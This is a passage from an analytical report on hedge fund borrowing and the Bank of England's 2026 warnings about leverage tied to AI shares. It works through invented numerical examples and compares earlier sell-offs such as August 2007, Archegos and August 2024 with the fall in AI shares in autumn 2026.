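Debt is 40% higher in each of the last three rows, but the risks differ. If the broker requires the fund's own money to be at least 25% of the value of its shares, a fund with leverage of 2 gets a margin call when its shares fall by about 33%. At leverage of 2.4, it gets one after a fall of about 22%.

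Even if leverage is unchanged, though, a larger fund has more to sell. After a 10% fall in share prices, the fund in the second row sells 28 instead of 20, an increase of 40%. Share prices have risen by only 20%, so its selling has also grown by about 17% relative to the value of the market. The prime broker has 40% more money at risk with the same client. The Bank was therefore right to take the increase seriously even if leverage ratios had not moved.

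The example assumes that the fund owns shares and has no hedge, so rising prices can easily explain the extra debt. Many hedge funds are hedged, and rising prices explain their extra debt less well. Suppose a fund with 100 of its own money holds 150 of shares and has sold 100 of borrowed shares. Its positions add up to 250, or 2.5 times its own money. If all shares rise by 20%, it gains 30 on the shares it holds and loses 20 on those it has sold, so its own money grows to 110. If it kept the same ratio, its positions would grow to 275, an increase of only 10%.

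A fund like this would need new investors, higher leverage or shares that did much better than the ones it had bet against to reach 40%. Some funds probably made such gains, since the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index rose 97% in roughly the first half of 2026 and the Bank had heard that hedge funds were increasingly concentrated in that sector. But a fund that had bet against those shares would have lost money.

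If neither fund trades, the 20% rise increases the hedged fund's leverage, because its positions are now worth 300, or 2.7 times its own money. The unhedged fund's leverage falls from 2 to about 1.7. A rising market can therefore push leverage up or down, depending on how many funds hedge.

Weak evidence suggests that leverage rose for a while in the spring. Share prices fell when the conflict in the Middle East began, then quickly recovered. To keep its leverage at 2, a fund would have had to cut its debt by 10% after a 5% fall in shares. In late March, the Bank's committee noted that hedge funds were still maintaining record balances. If the funds had not reduced their borrowing when prices fell, their leverage would have risen for a time. But the committee gave no date for the balances, so they may have been from before the fall.

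Rising prices could therefore explain much of the 40%, and perhaps all of it if funds that hedge little did most of the borrowing. The Bank's figures show that the amount of leverage in shares has grown, but not that the typical fund has become more leveraged.

### What the American data add

In the United States, advisers to private funds file Form PF with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, reporting the funds' own money as well as their exposures. *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's spring 2026 stability report, uses these filings to calculate hedge funds' leverage in two ways. Balance-sheet leverage is a fund's gross assets divided by its net assets. Gross notional leverage adds the face value of derivatives to the gross assets before dividing.

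The Federal Reserve adjusts each option for how far its value moves with the underlying asset, which the Bank of England's gross notional figure does not do. The option in the earlier example would therefore count as £20 million instead of £100 million. The Federal Reserve still adds long and short positions together, even when they offset each other.

Hedge funds' gross notional leverage was roughly unchanged in the third quarter of 2025, close to its highest level since the data began in 2013. Balance-sheet leverage at the fifteen largest funds rose slightly. Funds had reduced a popular trade that exploits small gaps between the prices of Treasury bonds and Treasury futures, but had largely replaced it with similar trades.

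Hedge funds' total assets grew by 14.8% in the year to that quarter, to $13.7 trillion, compared with an average of 9% a year since 2012. Rapid growth in assets with little change in leverage is roughly what one would expect from the example of the unhedged fund.

The Federal Reserve also surveys securities dealers about their lending, and in March 2026 most reported no change in hedge funds' use of borrowed cash since the end of 2025. This is weak evidence against a sharp rise in leverage, because the survey measures how common a change was among dealers, not how large it was. The published result is the percentage of dealers who saw an increase minus the percentage who saw a decrease, so a large increase at one or two big prime brokers would hardly affect it. Dealers expected demand for loans secured on securities to grow over the coming year, and planned to supply more of them.

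US broker-dealers were able to lend more without stretching their own balance sheets. Their assets grew by almost 20% in 2025, but their leverage stayed slightly below its median for the past decade, although these figures cover all their business and not only prime brokerage.

The American and British evidence both show that hedge funds' leverage is high by past standards and that shares are one of its uses. They differ on the direction of recent change, mainly because the two central banks measured different things. The Form PF ratios cover every kind of asset, including positions in government bonds and interest rates that can be very large, so the overall ratio might not move if leverage in shares rose while leverage in bonds fell. The periods also differ, as the latest returns in the spring report run only to September 2025, about a quarter of the way through the year in which the Bank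 of England's supervisors saw balances grow by 40%.

### Figures published since July

The Federal Reserve's stability report of 13 November 2026 said that hedge fund leverage had reached its highest level since 2013 and was concentrated in a small number of funds, according to *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese-language news story (樊, 2026). Funds used this leverage for a wide range of trades, in shares as well as in Treasury bonds and interest rate derivatives.

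This is better evidence of higher leverage than the 40% figure, because it is a ratio. But the spring report already showed leverage so close to its peak that a small rise would have set a record. Form PF data appear in the Federal Reserve's charts about two quarters late, so the new high probably dates from the first quarter of 2026, before the Bank of England's warning. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve had already described a steady rise in leverage over several years, across strategies that included shares.

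The Bank of England said in the summary of its November 2026 report that hedge fund leverage was still high by historical standards, although net repo borrowing had fallen somewhat since July. That passage is about government bonds and does not update the 40% figure. Funds could have repaid repo loans while borrowing more against shares, or the reverse.

Other recent figures also cover wider groups of borrowers or different assets. Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms* reported that dealers' net repo lending to important non-bank firms had risen from £100 billion to £200 billion since 2023, but those firms include pension funds as well as hedge funds. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warned about rising leverage in investment funds, a broader category than hedge funds.

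### Data that would show whether leverage has risen

The most useful additional data would be how much of their own money the funds behind the 40% figure had at the beginning and end of the same year. If their borrowing grew by 40% and their own money by 35%, their leverage barely changed. If that money grew by only 10%, a fund that began with leverage of 2 would have ended with about 2.3.

Figures on where the funds' new capital came from would help, because a fund that grew through trading profits may lose them again if the same shares fall, while new investors' money does not depend on past gains in those shares. Separate figures for long and short positions would show how much of the growth was in hedged trades, but they would need to cover both loans and derivatives, because a fund can replace one with the other.

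Average leverage can hide the funds most likely to cause trouble. Suppose ten funds each have 100 of their own money. Nine have leverage of 2 and the tenth has leverage of 6, so the average is 2.4. If the tenth fund's leverage rises to 8 while that of two others falls to 1, the average is still 2.4. But a 12.5% fall in the shares it holds would now wipe out the tenth fund's own money, compared with about 17% before. Since the Federal Reserve has found high leverage concentrated in relatively few funds, figures for the most leveraged tenth of equity funds would be more informative than another average.

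The Office of Financial Research, a body within the US Treasury, comes closest to publishing such data. It releases Form PF totals by type of fund, so readers can separate leverage at funds specialising in shares from leverage at bond-trading funds. However, some of the largest borrowers are multi-strategy funds, which trade shares, bonds and much else with the same pool of capital. No one can say how much of that capital supports the shares, because a loss on any trade reduces the capital available for all of them.

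The monthly margin debt total from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, is more up to date but less suited to measuring hedge funds' borrowing. It includes loans to private investors as well as funds, excludes positions taken through swaps, and does not show how much the borrowers' shares are worth.

Information on lending terms would also help. If prime brokers had lowered the margin they require on the same shares from 30% to 25%, a fund's maximum leverage would have risen from 3.3 to 4. Funds might not have used the extra borrowing capacity yet, but they could do so quickly. Figures on the funds' spare cash would be useful too.

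## How far the borrowed money depends on AI

The Bank of England's only published direct evidence that hedge funds were betting borrowed money on AI came from people in the markets. They suggested that the funds' share positions had become more concentrated in sectors such as semiconductors "in recent months", while AI-linked shares were climbing. The Bank gave no figure. But AI companies now make up so much of the American stock market that the funds probably have a large exposure to them even if those people were wrong.

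### Conversations and trade reports

Market intelligence is weaker evidence than the trade reports that firms must file by law, because the fund managers and dealers who talk to Bank staff choose what to mention, and staff cannot add up their answers. A fund manager knows the fund's own positions but has to guess at rivals' positions, and several contacts may have heard the same story from the same broker. "More concentrated" could mean that the typical fund had raised the share of its holdings in chip companies from 20% to 25%, or to 50%.

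Trade reports are more precise, and the Bank's December search for hidden positions in key AI shares shows that staff can separate those shares from the rest. But the figures the Bank published in July divide hedge funds' loans and derivatives only by currency, so readers cannot tell how much of the borrowing supports AI shares.

However, conversations can reveal changes in behaviour before the reported data do, which is partly why Bank staff value them. The published figures miss most of the first half of 2026, when the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of large US-listed chip companies rose 97%.

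The funds could also have become more concentrated without buying any shares. Suppose a fund began the year with 20% of its holdings in chip shares. If those rose 97% and its other shares rose 10%, chip shares would make up 31% of its holdings by late June. The fund would be as exposed to a fall in chip shares as one that had reached 31% by buying more of them, but it would not have borrowed anything to increase its exposure.

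Other funds buy chip shares without any view on AI. Momentum funds buy whatever has risen most in recent months and sell when the trend turns. The Bank listed "correlated momentum-driven positions" among the things that could worsen a fall in AI shares.

The 40% rise in prime brokerage balances covers borrowing against shares of every kind, but the public can easily mistake it for a rise in borrowing to bet on AI. In the Bank of England's (2026) transcript of the July press conference, a reporter asked about hedge funds that use leverage to invest in AI, and Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, answered with the 40% figure. She then spoke of a possible spillover from "the equity markets in AI firms" to gilts, which is plausible.

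### What prime brokers can see

Prime brokers know their own clients' positions in detail. Large ones such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley send clients regular reports on what hedge funds are buying and selling, and newspapers often report their findings. The reports usually give two ratios, gross exposure and net exposure. Gross exposure is the value of the shares a fund holds plus the value of the borrowed shares it has sold (its short positions), divided by the fund's own money. Net exposure is the same calculation with the short positions subtracted instead of added.

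If a fund with $100 million of its own money holds $200 million of shares and has sold another $200 million short, its gross exposure is four times its own money and its net exposure is zero. When gross exposure rises across many funds but net exposure stays flat, the funds have mostly added hedged positions, whereas if both rise, they are betting more on higher prices. Brokers' figures for these ratios would therefore help in interpreting the Bank's 40% figure.

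Brokers also measure crowding, for example by counting how many funds have a company among their largest holdings. Suppose twenty funds each hold $2 billion of shares in a chip company, and $4 billion of its shares trade each day. If one fund sells half its holding and keeps its sales to a tenth of each day's trading, it needs two and a half days. If all twenty do the same and together keep to that limit, they need fifty days. A fund that looks only at its own position could therefore badly overestimate how easily it can sell.

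Each broker sees only part of the market because large funds spread their positions among several. Investment managers also publish their holdings of US shares each quarter, but those filings leave out short positions and most swaps. A broker's report of heavy crowding in chip shares would support the Bank's market intelligence, but it would not establish how much money was involved.

### The weight of AI companies in the market

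The Bank of England calculated that AI companies make up about half of the value of the S&P 500, up from around a quarter in 2022. This means they tripled in value relative to the other companies in the index. The S&P 500 makes up about half of the value of the world's stock markets, so these American companies alone are worth about a quarter of the total.

The calculation errs on the high side because it counts the whole value of each company in the group as AI, including Alphabet's advertising business. Bank staff picked the companies from the holdings of investment funds that focus on AI. They also applied the index's June 2026 membership to earlier years, so the increase comes from growth in the companies' value, not from new members joining the index.

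If AI shares fell 30% and no others moved, the S&P 500 would now fall 15%, compared with 7.5% if AI shares had the same weight in the index as in 2022.

As a rough baseline, if the dollar shares behind UK banks' margin loans to hedge funds resembled the S&P 500, about half would be AI shares, even if no fund had sought them out. The market intelligence suggests a higher proportion. The proportion could be below half if funds that specialise in smaller companies or other sectors do much of the borrowing.

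The weight of AI companies has also grown in the main indices of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, though it has stayed low in the UK. The low UK weight limits the exposure of people who invest in British index funds, but it does little to protect London's prime brokers, which lend mainly against American shares.

New listings could raise the American figure further. By July, SpaceX, which the Bank counts as partly an AI company, had carried out the largest share offering in history. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, broke that record in November, the Associated Press reported. The Bank noted that large offerings would also test whether investors wanted more exposure to the sector.

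The link between leverage and AI is easiest to see in leveraged ETFs, because each publishes what it tracks. But private individuals hold most of these ETFs, so the ETFs' growth is a poor guide to what hedge funds are doing.

### High prices inside and outside AI

The Bank's preferred measure of share prices is the excess CAPE yield. CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, is the level of a share index divided by its companies' average yearly earnings, usually over the past ten years and after inflation. The excess CAPE yield is one divided by this ratio, minus the real (after-inflation) yield on a government bond.

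The table uses invented numbers to show how the measure works. In the first row, the index is 7,000 and average earnings are 175, so the CAPE is 40 and its inverse is 2.5%. With a real bond yield of 2%, the excess yield is 0.5 percentage points.

| Case | Index | Earnings | Earnings yield | Real bond yield | Excess yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, ten-year average earnings | 7,000 | 175 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.5 |
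| Bond yields rise | 7,000 | 175 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0 |
| Shares fall 20% | 5,600 | 175 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.1 |
| Shares fall 20% and bond yields rise | 5,600 | 175 | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| Forecast earnings three years ahead | 7,000 | 350 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0 |
| Earnings turn out 30% below the forecast | 7,000 | 245 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.5 |

The second row shows that shares can become more expensive relative to bonds even if share prices don't change. Interest rates rose after the conflict in the Middle East began, which may explain some of the measure's fall in 2026.

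In July the Bank of England said the S&P 500's excess yield was close to dot-com levels, and Bailey told reporters that it had already reached them. Without the thirty shares most affected by AI, the excess yield was still around its lowest since 2007. Bank staff used JPMorgan's list of those shares, which is a different group from the one they used for the index weights.

The Bank is probably right that high prices are not confined to AI, although leaving out thirty shares does not remove all the optimism about AI. Electricity producers' share prices, for example, may be higher because investors expect demand from data centres. The British market is a separate check because AI companies have little weight there. In December 2025 the Bank put UK share prices close to their "most stretched" since the 2008 financial crisis, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

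A hedge fund that had avoided AI companies could therefore still have borrowed to buy expensive shares. Higher interest rates or a weaker economy could lower the price of those shares without any bad news about AI.

### What could change investors' minds about AI

Forecasts of AI companies' earnings assume that the companies can build what they have planned. Data centres need chips, cooling equipment, electricity and water, and a few specialised companies, many of them in East Asia, dominate much of the chip supply chain. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that one question is whether water systems can keep up with the pace of building that markets expect. At the same hearing, Bailey said people closer to the industry had told him that data centres need a very steady supply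 of power and that renewables alone do not yet provide it.

The forecasts also depend on customers paying for AI. Tasks that involve long chains of reasoning use more computing, and the Bank of England warned that they could be too expensive for widespread use. Even where AI works well, businesses may take time to trust it with important work, so revenue may arrive long after the technology is ready.

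Bailey told the July press conference that he was "very positive on AI", according to the Bank of England transcript. He thought it was most likely the next general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across the whole economy. But he said earlier technologies of this kind took longer to produce benefits than people expected, because they needed further inventions to make them useful, though AI might be quicker.

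He also observed that "everybody is priced to be a winner at the moment", and that most people can no longer name the companies that first led the internet. Suppose investors value each of five AI companies at $100 billion because they expect it to dominate a new market. If that market can support companies worth only $300 billion in total, the five will eventually lose 40% of their combined value, even if AI does everything its developers have promised. A hedge fund that had borrowed to buy shares in all five could fail as their prices fell.

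The AI build-out also depends on outside finance, and five large technology companies provide much of the revenue of chip makers and data centre builders. If higher borrowing costs led even one or two of them to cut spending, investors would have to lower their forecasts for many suppliers at once. A fund with shares in ten AI companies may therefore be much less diversified than it looks.

Circular deals make the companies depend on one another even more. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and a profit of $7 billion before other costs. In cash, it is $3 billion worse off, and it owns a stake in the developer. The deal can still make sense if the developer attracts paying customers. If it does not, the chip maker loses the value of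 its stake and its future sales to the developer at the same time. Investors who see only the sales figure may mistake it for independent demand.

In November, Bailey said a loss of public trust in AI could also cause trouble, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

### Whether earnings justify the prices

The best argument for high share prices is that companies have been earning more. Good results in the first quarter of 2026 supported them and led to higher forecasts. If a company's share price and its expected earnings both double, the shares are no more expensive relative to earnings than before.

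This argument explains at least part of the rise in chip shares. In December 2025, analysts expected the five large technology companies to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion, much of which would go to chip makers. But chip shares rose 97% in six months. If chip companies' expected earnings had risen by 60%, for example, investors would still have been paying 23% more for each dollar of expected earnings. The Bank did not publish an earnings forecast for chip companies, so its figures are not enough to work out how much of the rise came from better prospects.

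CAPE also makes fast-growing companies look more expensive, because it averages in years when they earned far less. To allow for this, the Bank of England calculated an excess yield from analysts' earnings forecasts for three years ahead. That measure was historically low too, even though forecasts had gone up. So by past standards, investors were getting little extra return for the risk of holding shares, even if the forecasts were right. If earnings turned out 30% lower, as in the last row of the table, half the extra return would disappear.

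Earnings can also look better during a building boom than they will afterwards, because of how companies account for equipment. Suppose a technology company buys chips for $100 that cost the chip maker $40 to produce. The chip maker reports a $60 profit straight away. The buyer expects the chips to last five years, so it records a cost of $20 a year. Together, the two companies report $40 more profit in the first year, before any customer has paid for an AI service. If the buyer orders nothing the next year, the chip maker doesn't earn another $60, but the buyer still records a $20 cost.

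If the chips last only three years, the yearly cost is $33. The Bank said the evidence on how long they last is mixed. Shortages and demand for older chips suggest a long life, but rapid innovation could shorten it.

Higher earnings therefore justify some of the rise in AI shares, but they are a poor guide to what would happen to those shares if spending on data centres slowed. That is when funds that had borrowed against the shares would most need them to hold their value.

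### Hedged against the market but not against AI

How well a hedge fund's short positions protect it against a fall in AI shares depends on what it has sold short. The table compares two funds, each with $100 million of its own money and $200 million of chip shares. The first has sold short $200 million of the S&P 500 and the second $200 million of software shares, so both have a net exposure of zero. The price changes are illustrative.

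| Event | Fund that sold the S&P 500 | Fund that sold software shares |
|---|---|---|
| All shares fall 20% | no loss | no loss |
| AI disappoints: chips −30%, S&P 500 −15%, software +5% | loses $30 million | loses $70 million |
| Crowded funds unwind: chips −10%, S&P 500 unchanged, software +5% | loses $20 million | loses $30 million |

The second fund has in effect bet on AI twice. In early 2026, new AI models led investors to doubt whether some software businesses would survive, so chip and software shares can react to AI news in opposite ways. If AI disappointed, software shares might recover while chip shares fell. A prime broker that looked only at net exposure would see no difference between the two funds.

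The S&P 500's concentration in AI companies worries the Bank, but it also makes shorting the index a better hedge against a general fall in AI shares. AI companies are now half of the index, so the first fund gains $30 million on its short position when AI disappoints. At AI companies' 2022 weight, it would have gained only $15 million.

In the last row, crowded funds cause the fall by closing their positions. The S&P 500 does not move, so the first fund's hedge earns nothing.

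Because funds hedge, there is good reason to doubt that all the borrowed money is a bet on rising AI shares. Hedging is weaker evidence that the money is safe, particularly if many funds have chosen the same hedge.

### Prices in November 2026

AI shares had fallen sharply by the time the Bank published its next report, on 26 November. The Bank still judged share prices too high on some measures and heavily dependent on technology companies making the profits that markets expect from AI, according to a Hong Kong news story, 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). The ECB reached a similar view that month, calling the earnings expectations behind current prices "very ambitious" and adding that circular financing made the real demand for AI hard to gauge.

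Shares could still look expensive partly because government bond yields had risen further since July. In the earlier table, a 20% fall in shares lifts the excess yield from 0.5 to 1.1 points. If real bond yields also rise by half a point, the excess yield reaches only 0.6 points, so shares are hardly any cheaper relative to bonds than before the fall.

The triggers that the Bank of England described in July had also begun to have an effect. It reported "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn. It linked the volatility to uncertainty about how fast companies could build data centres and how much of their investment would turn into earnings.

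More evidence that some of the borrowed money was in AI emerged in the autumn. The Bank said that some hedge funds had amplified the recent market moves by reducing their borrowing, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). AI companies, led by the chip maker Nvidia, had seen the largest price swings, so at least some of those funds had probably lost money on AI shares or on positions tied to them. This evidence is stronger than the conversations behind the July warning because it concerns what funds did when prices moved. But it cannot show how much they held in AI, since a fund that loses money on chip shares may sell something else.

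## Past sell-offs, and the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Leveraged investors have had to sell shares quickly several times in the past twenty years. In 2007 and 2021 their losses were very large, but the wider market hardly moved. In August 2024 share prices fell around the world in a single day and recovered within weeks. The fall in AI shares that began in October 2026 was slower and deeper. Hedge funds cut their positions quickly, but the published figures mostly do not show whether they were forced to.

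| Episode | Who had borrowed | What set off the selling | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | quantitative share funds | probably one fund's need for cash | about 25% in three days for a typical leveraged strategy; the S&P 500 rose over the week |
| March 2021 | Archegos | a share sale by ViacomCBS | 52% in four days for ViacomCBS; the S&P 500 rose slightly |
| August 2024 | investors who had borrowed yen, among others | a Japanese rate rise and weak US jobs figures | 12% in a day for Japanese shares, 3% for the S&P 500 |
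| Autumn 2026 | hedge funds and leveraged ETFs, among others | higher interest rates, US elections and doubts about AI spending | about 18% in six and a half weeks for the Nasdaq Composite |

### August 2007: heavy losses in a calm market

Quantitative share funds use statistical models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short. They hold similar amounts of each, so a general fall in the market should cost them little. The profit on each position is small, so they borrow heavily to make it worthwhile. In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the best-known of these funds suffered very large losses.

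In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type as the funds' because they could not see the funds' own trades. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, on the theory that both moves will partly reverse. Its average profit fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so a fund had to borrow more to earn as much as before.

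The strategy lost 1.16% on the Tuesday, 2.83% on the Wednesday and 2.86% on the Thursday. These losses are for a fund that held $1 of shares and sold $1 short for each $1 of its own money. Khandani and Lo thought that $8 of positions for each $1 was more realistic in 2007, which makes every gain and loss four times as large. A fund with that much leverage would have lost about 25% over the three days. On the Friday the strategy gained 5.92%, or almost 24% with the higher leverage.

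A fund that kept its leverage at that level throughout would have ended the Friday about 7% below its value on the Monday evening. If it had halved its positions on the Thursday night, it would have been down 16%, and if it had closed them all, 25%. The funds that had to sell therefore did much worse than those that could wait, although they had made the same investments.

Khandani and Lo argue that a large fund or a bank's trading desk quickly closed a portfolio of this kind, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Similar funds then lost money on both the shares they held and those they had sold short, and began to close positions too. Khandani and Lo later used records of individual trades to date the main wave of selling to the morning of Monday 6 August, and found a shorter burst on 1 August.

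The evidence for this is circumstantial, because nobody has publicly identified the first seller. But the quick rebound supports it. Prices would have been unlikely to recover by the Friday if bad news about the companies had caused the losses.

The S&P 500 rose by 1.4% over the same week, despite a 3% fall on the Thursday. The selling ended when funds had cut their positions, and some also raised new money. Goldman Sachs and outside investors put $3 billion into one of the bank's funds that had lost around 30%. The funds and their investors bore the losses, and no large prime broker failed as a result.

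The August 2007 sell-off is good evidence that hedging against the market does not protect a fund from other funds with the same positions, which is one of the Bank's worries about semiconductor shares. But it is a poor guide to how much a fund might lose in 2026, because share-picking hedge funds now appear to use much less leverage than the quantitative funds did then. EconoTimes' *Goldman U.S. Long-Short Clients Cut Leverage as Tech Leads Net Selling* (2026) reports that in early November 2026, Goldman Sachs' American clients that pick shares by studying companies had about $2 of positions for each $1 of their own money.

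### March 2021: Archegos and its banks

Archegos was a family office that managed the fortune of one man, Bill Hwang. Because it had no outside investors, regulators asked for less information from it than from hedge funds. US prosecutors later said that by March 2021 it had about $36 billion of its own money and positions worth $160 billion. That is leverage of about 4.4, so a fall of about 23% in the shares it held would have left it with nothing.

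Archegos had put most of this into a small number of companies, including the American broadcasters ViacomCBS and Discovery and the Chinese search company Baidu. It used total return swaps with several prime brokers. The banks bought the shares to hedge the swaps, so the public record listed them as the owners and did not name Archegos. Each bank knew the size of its own trades, but none saw the whole position. Archegos also misled them about it, and a US jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024.

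The trigger was an ordinary piece of company news, ViacomCBS's announcement on 22 March 2021 that it would sell $3 billion of new shares. Its share price fell from about $100 that evening to $48 four trading days later. By 25 March, Archegos could not meet its margin calls. Its banks discussed selling slowly and together but did not agree to. The next day several of them sold huge blocks of shares, while the S&P 500 rose 1.7%.

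The banks that sold early lost little or nothing. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley $911 million and UBS $861 million. Including smaller losses at other banks, the total was more than $10 billion.

Credit Suisse's board asked the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the firm published its findings in July 2021. It found no fraud or illegal conduct by the bank's staff, but it blamed the prime brokerage business for chasing short-term profits and the risk managers for failing to restrain it. Archegos had repeatedly exceeded the bank's risk limits, and staff had excused the breaches or been slow to act on them. The bank had earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020.

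The bank had also agreed in 2019 to a standard margin of only 7.5% on Archegos's swaps. It could have demanded more at short notice, but it was still negotiating higher margins when Archegos failed.

A margin of 7.5% gives a bank little protection. Suppose a bank holds $20 billion of shares as a hedge against a client's swaps and has $1.5 billion of margin. If the client fails and the bank sells the shares for 25% less than they were worth when the client last paid, it loses $5 billion on the shares, or $3.5 billion after taking the margin. A margin of 25%, or $5 billion, would have covered the loss.

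Archegos shows that losses can reach banks even when the market as a whole is rising, and why figures from a single prime broker can mislead. But the danger came from its extreme concentration in a few shares, so it is a weaker guide to the broad rise in borrowing behind the July 2026 warning.

### August 2024: a fall that reversed within weeks

The Bank compared 2026 with the summer of 2024 because leveraged ETFs had grown quickly before both. But in 2024 the most discussed leverage was in the yen carry trade, in which an investor borrows yen at a low interest rate and buys assets with a higher return elsewhere. The trade works as long as the yen does not rise much.

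For example, an investor with $100,000 of margin borrows ¥160 million when a dollar costs ¥160 and uses the money to buy $1 million of American shares. If the yen strengthens to 145 to the dollar, repaying the loan costs $1.1 million. The investor has lost the whole margin, even if the shares have not fallen.

The yen did strengthen by about that much between early July and 5 August 2024. The Bank of Japan raised interest rates on 31 July, and two days later the US government published weak jobs figures. Japan's Topix share index fell 12% on Monday 5 August, its worst day since 1987, and the S&P 500 fell 3%. The American technology shares that had led the market had already been falling. Nvidia lost more than a quarter of its value between 10 July and 7 August.

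In a bulletin on the episode later that month, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, concluded that leveraged investors had made the fall much larger than the news justified. As prices swung more, brokers raised margins and investors closed positions. The BIS estimated the yen carry trade at ¥40 trillion ($250 billion), but stressed that the figure was rough because much of the trade takes place through derivatives that the data capture poorly.

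The VIX, an index of the price swings that investors expect in the S&P 500, rose from about 23 on the Friday to above 65 that morning, and closed near 39. In the BIS's quarterly review that September, Karamfil Todorov and Grigory Vilkov traced most of the early jump to dealers quoting wide gaps between buying and selling prices for options that few people were trading. The peak therefore overstated how frightened investors were, but it could still matter because some funds and brokers use the VIX to set their risk limits.

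Japanese shares rose about 10% the next day, and on 7 August the Bank of Japan's deputy governor said the bank would not raise rates while markets were unstable. The S&P 500 had regained its August losses by mid-month. In its record published on 2 October 2024, the FPC called the volatility short-lived and said it showed how leveraged positions can amplify a shock. It also noted that share prices were soon stretched again.

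The episode is evidence that selling can spread within hours between markets with little in common. Markets recovered quickly partly because the original news was not very bad and a central bank could help by promising to wait. In autumn 2026 investors had more lasting reasons to sell AI shares, and interest rates were rising.

### October to December 2026: the fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index of shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell in two stages. The table gives its closing level on selected days. The figure for the record is estimated from the later percentage falls.

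| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | about 27,600 | 0% |
| 20 October | 26,425 | 4% |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 12% |
| 13 November | 25,136 | 9% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18% |
| 27 November | 24,130 | 13% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12% |

No single dramatic piece of news started the fall. US interest rates had climbed late in the summer, and investors had begun to doubt whether heavily indebted data centre companies could keep borrowing. On 20 October the index was still only 4% below its record, based on the closing level in EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Ends Almost Unchanged After a Volatile Session for AI Stocks* (2026). Two days later it fell 2.6%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026).

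Investors sold again after the US midterm elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress and several governorships, because they feared that the winners would slow the building of data centres. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, its largest one-day fall since April 2025, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 12%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia lost 9% and its rival Advanced Micro Devices 17%. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American data centre capacity expected in 2028.

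The chip index closed at its lowest level in more than six months, so anyone who had bought it since the spring and still held it was losing money. If the Bank's market contacts were right that hedge funds had become more concentrated in semiconductors shortly before July, some of the funds' newest positions were also losing money.

Prices partly recovered the following week. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) put the index at 25,136 on 13 November. Hindustan Times' *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street* (2026) had already said that investors no longer thought buying AI shares was a "no-brainer".

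In the second, worse stage, the Nasdaq Composite fell 10% in the week to 20 November. Just over half of that came on the Friday, when it lost 5.3% and the chip index lost 10.7%. Nvidia's quarterly results and Anthropic's stock market debut did not help, though investors had hoped they would. Nvidia's revenue had grown 103% in a year, but its shares fell 23% in the week, to 48% below their 6 October level. A fund that had bought them on that date with leverage of 2 would have lost 96% of its own money.

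Nvidia's shares had lost more than 25% since a scandal earlier in the month brought down its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Part of the fall therefore had little to do with leverage or demand for AI.

The two worst days of that week were Thursday 19 and Friday 20 November. On the Thursday, more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On the Friday, the index lost 3.7% even though most shares outside technology rose. If AI companies make up half of the index, as the Bank calculated, and the other half was unchanged overall, AI shares fell by about 7.4% on average that day. Funds under pressure to raise cash tend to sell whatever they can, so Thursday's broad fall looks more like the result of forced selling than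 Friday's narrow one does. But worry about interest rates could also have lowered nearly every share.

The losses were heavy in Asia, where many suppliers of AI hardware are based. Taiwan's main index fell 17.5% in the week to 20 November and South Korea's fell 8%.

### How much hedge funds sold

Prime brokers published more about hedge funds during these weeks than the Bank had in July. They usually report gross and net exposure as percentages, which they call gross and net leverage. Different brokers' ratios are not comparable, because each broker has its own clients and its own way of counting.

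In October, the net leverage of Goldman Sachs' hedge fund clients fell by 4.2 percentage points to 73.4%, according to the bank's figures in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. They sold about $20 billion of technology shares in two weeks, nearly as much as the $23 billion they had sold during the July sell-off. Funds that pick shares by studying companies lost 3.5% in October, and funds that use computer models lost 3.6%. It was the first month in which both groups lost more than 3% since Goldman Sachs' records began in 2016.

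Between 8 and 14 October, the funds sold as much in AI-related shares as they had bought, net of sales, since the beginning of 2025. The selling was rapid, but it also suggests that their earlier net purchases had been fairly small. If the five days of AI selling were part of the $20 billion of technology sales, these funds had added less than $20 billion to their AI holdings through net purchases in 21 months, and most of the growth in the value of those holdings must have come from rising prices. This supports the view that hedge funds became concentrated in AI largely by keeping shares they already owned, although the figures cover only one broker's clients.

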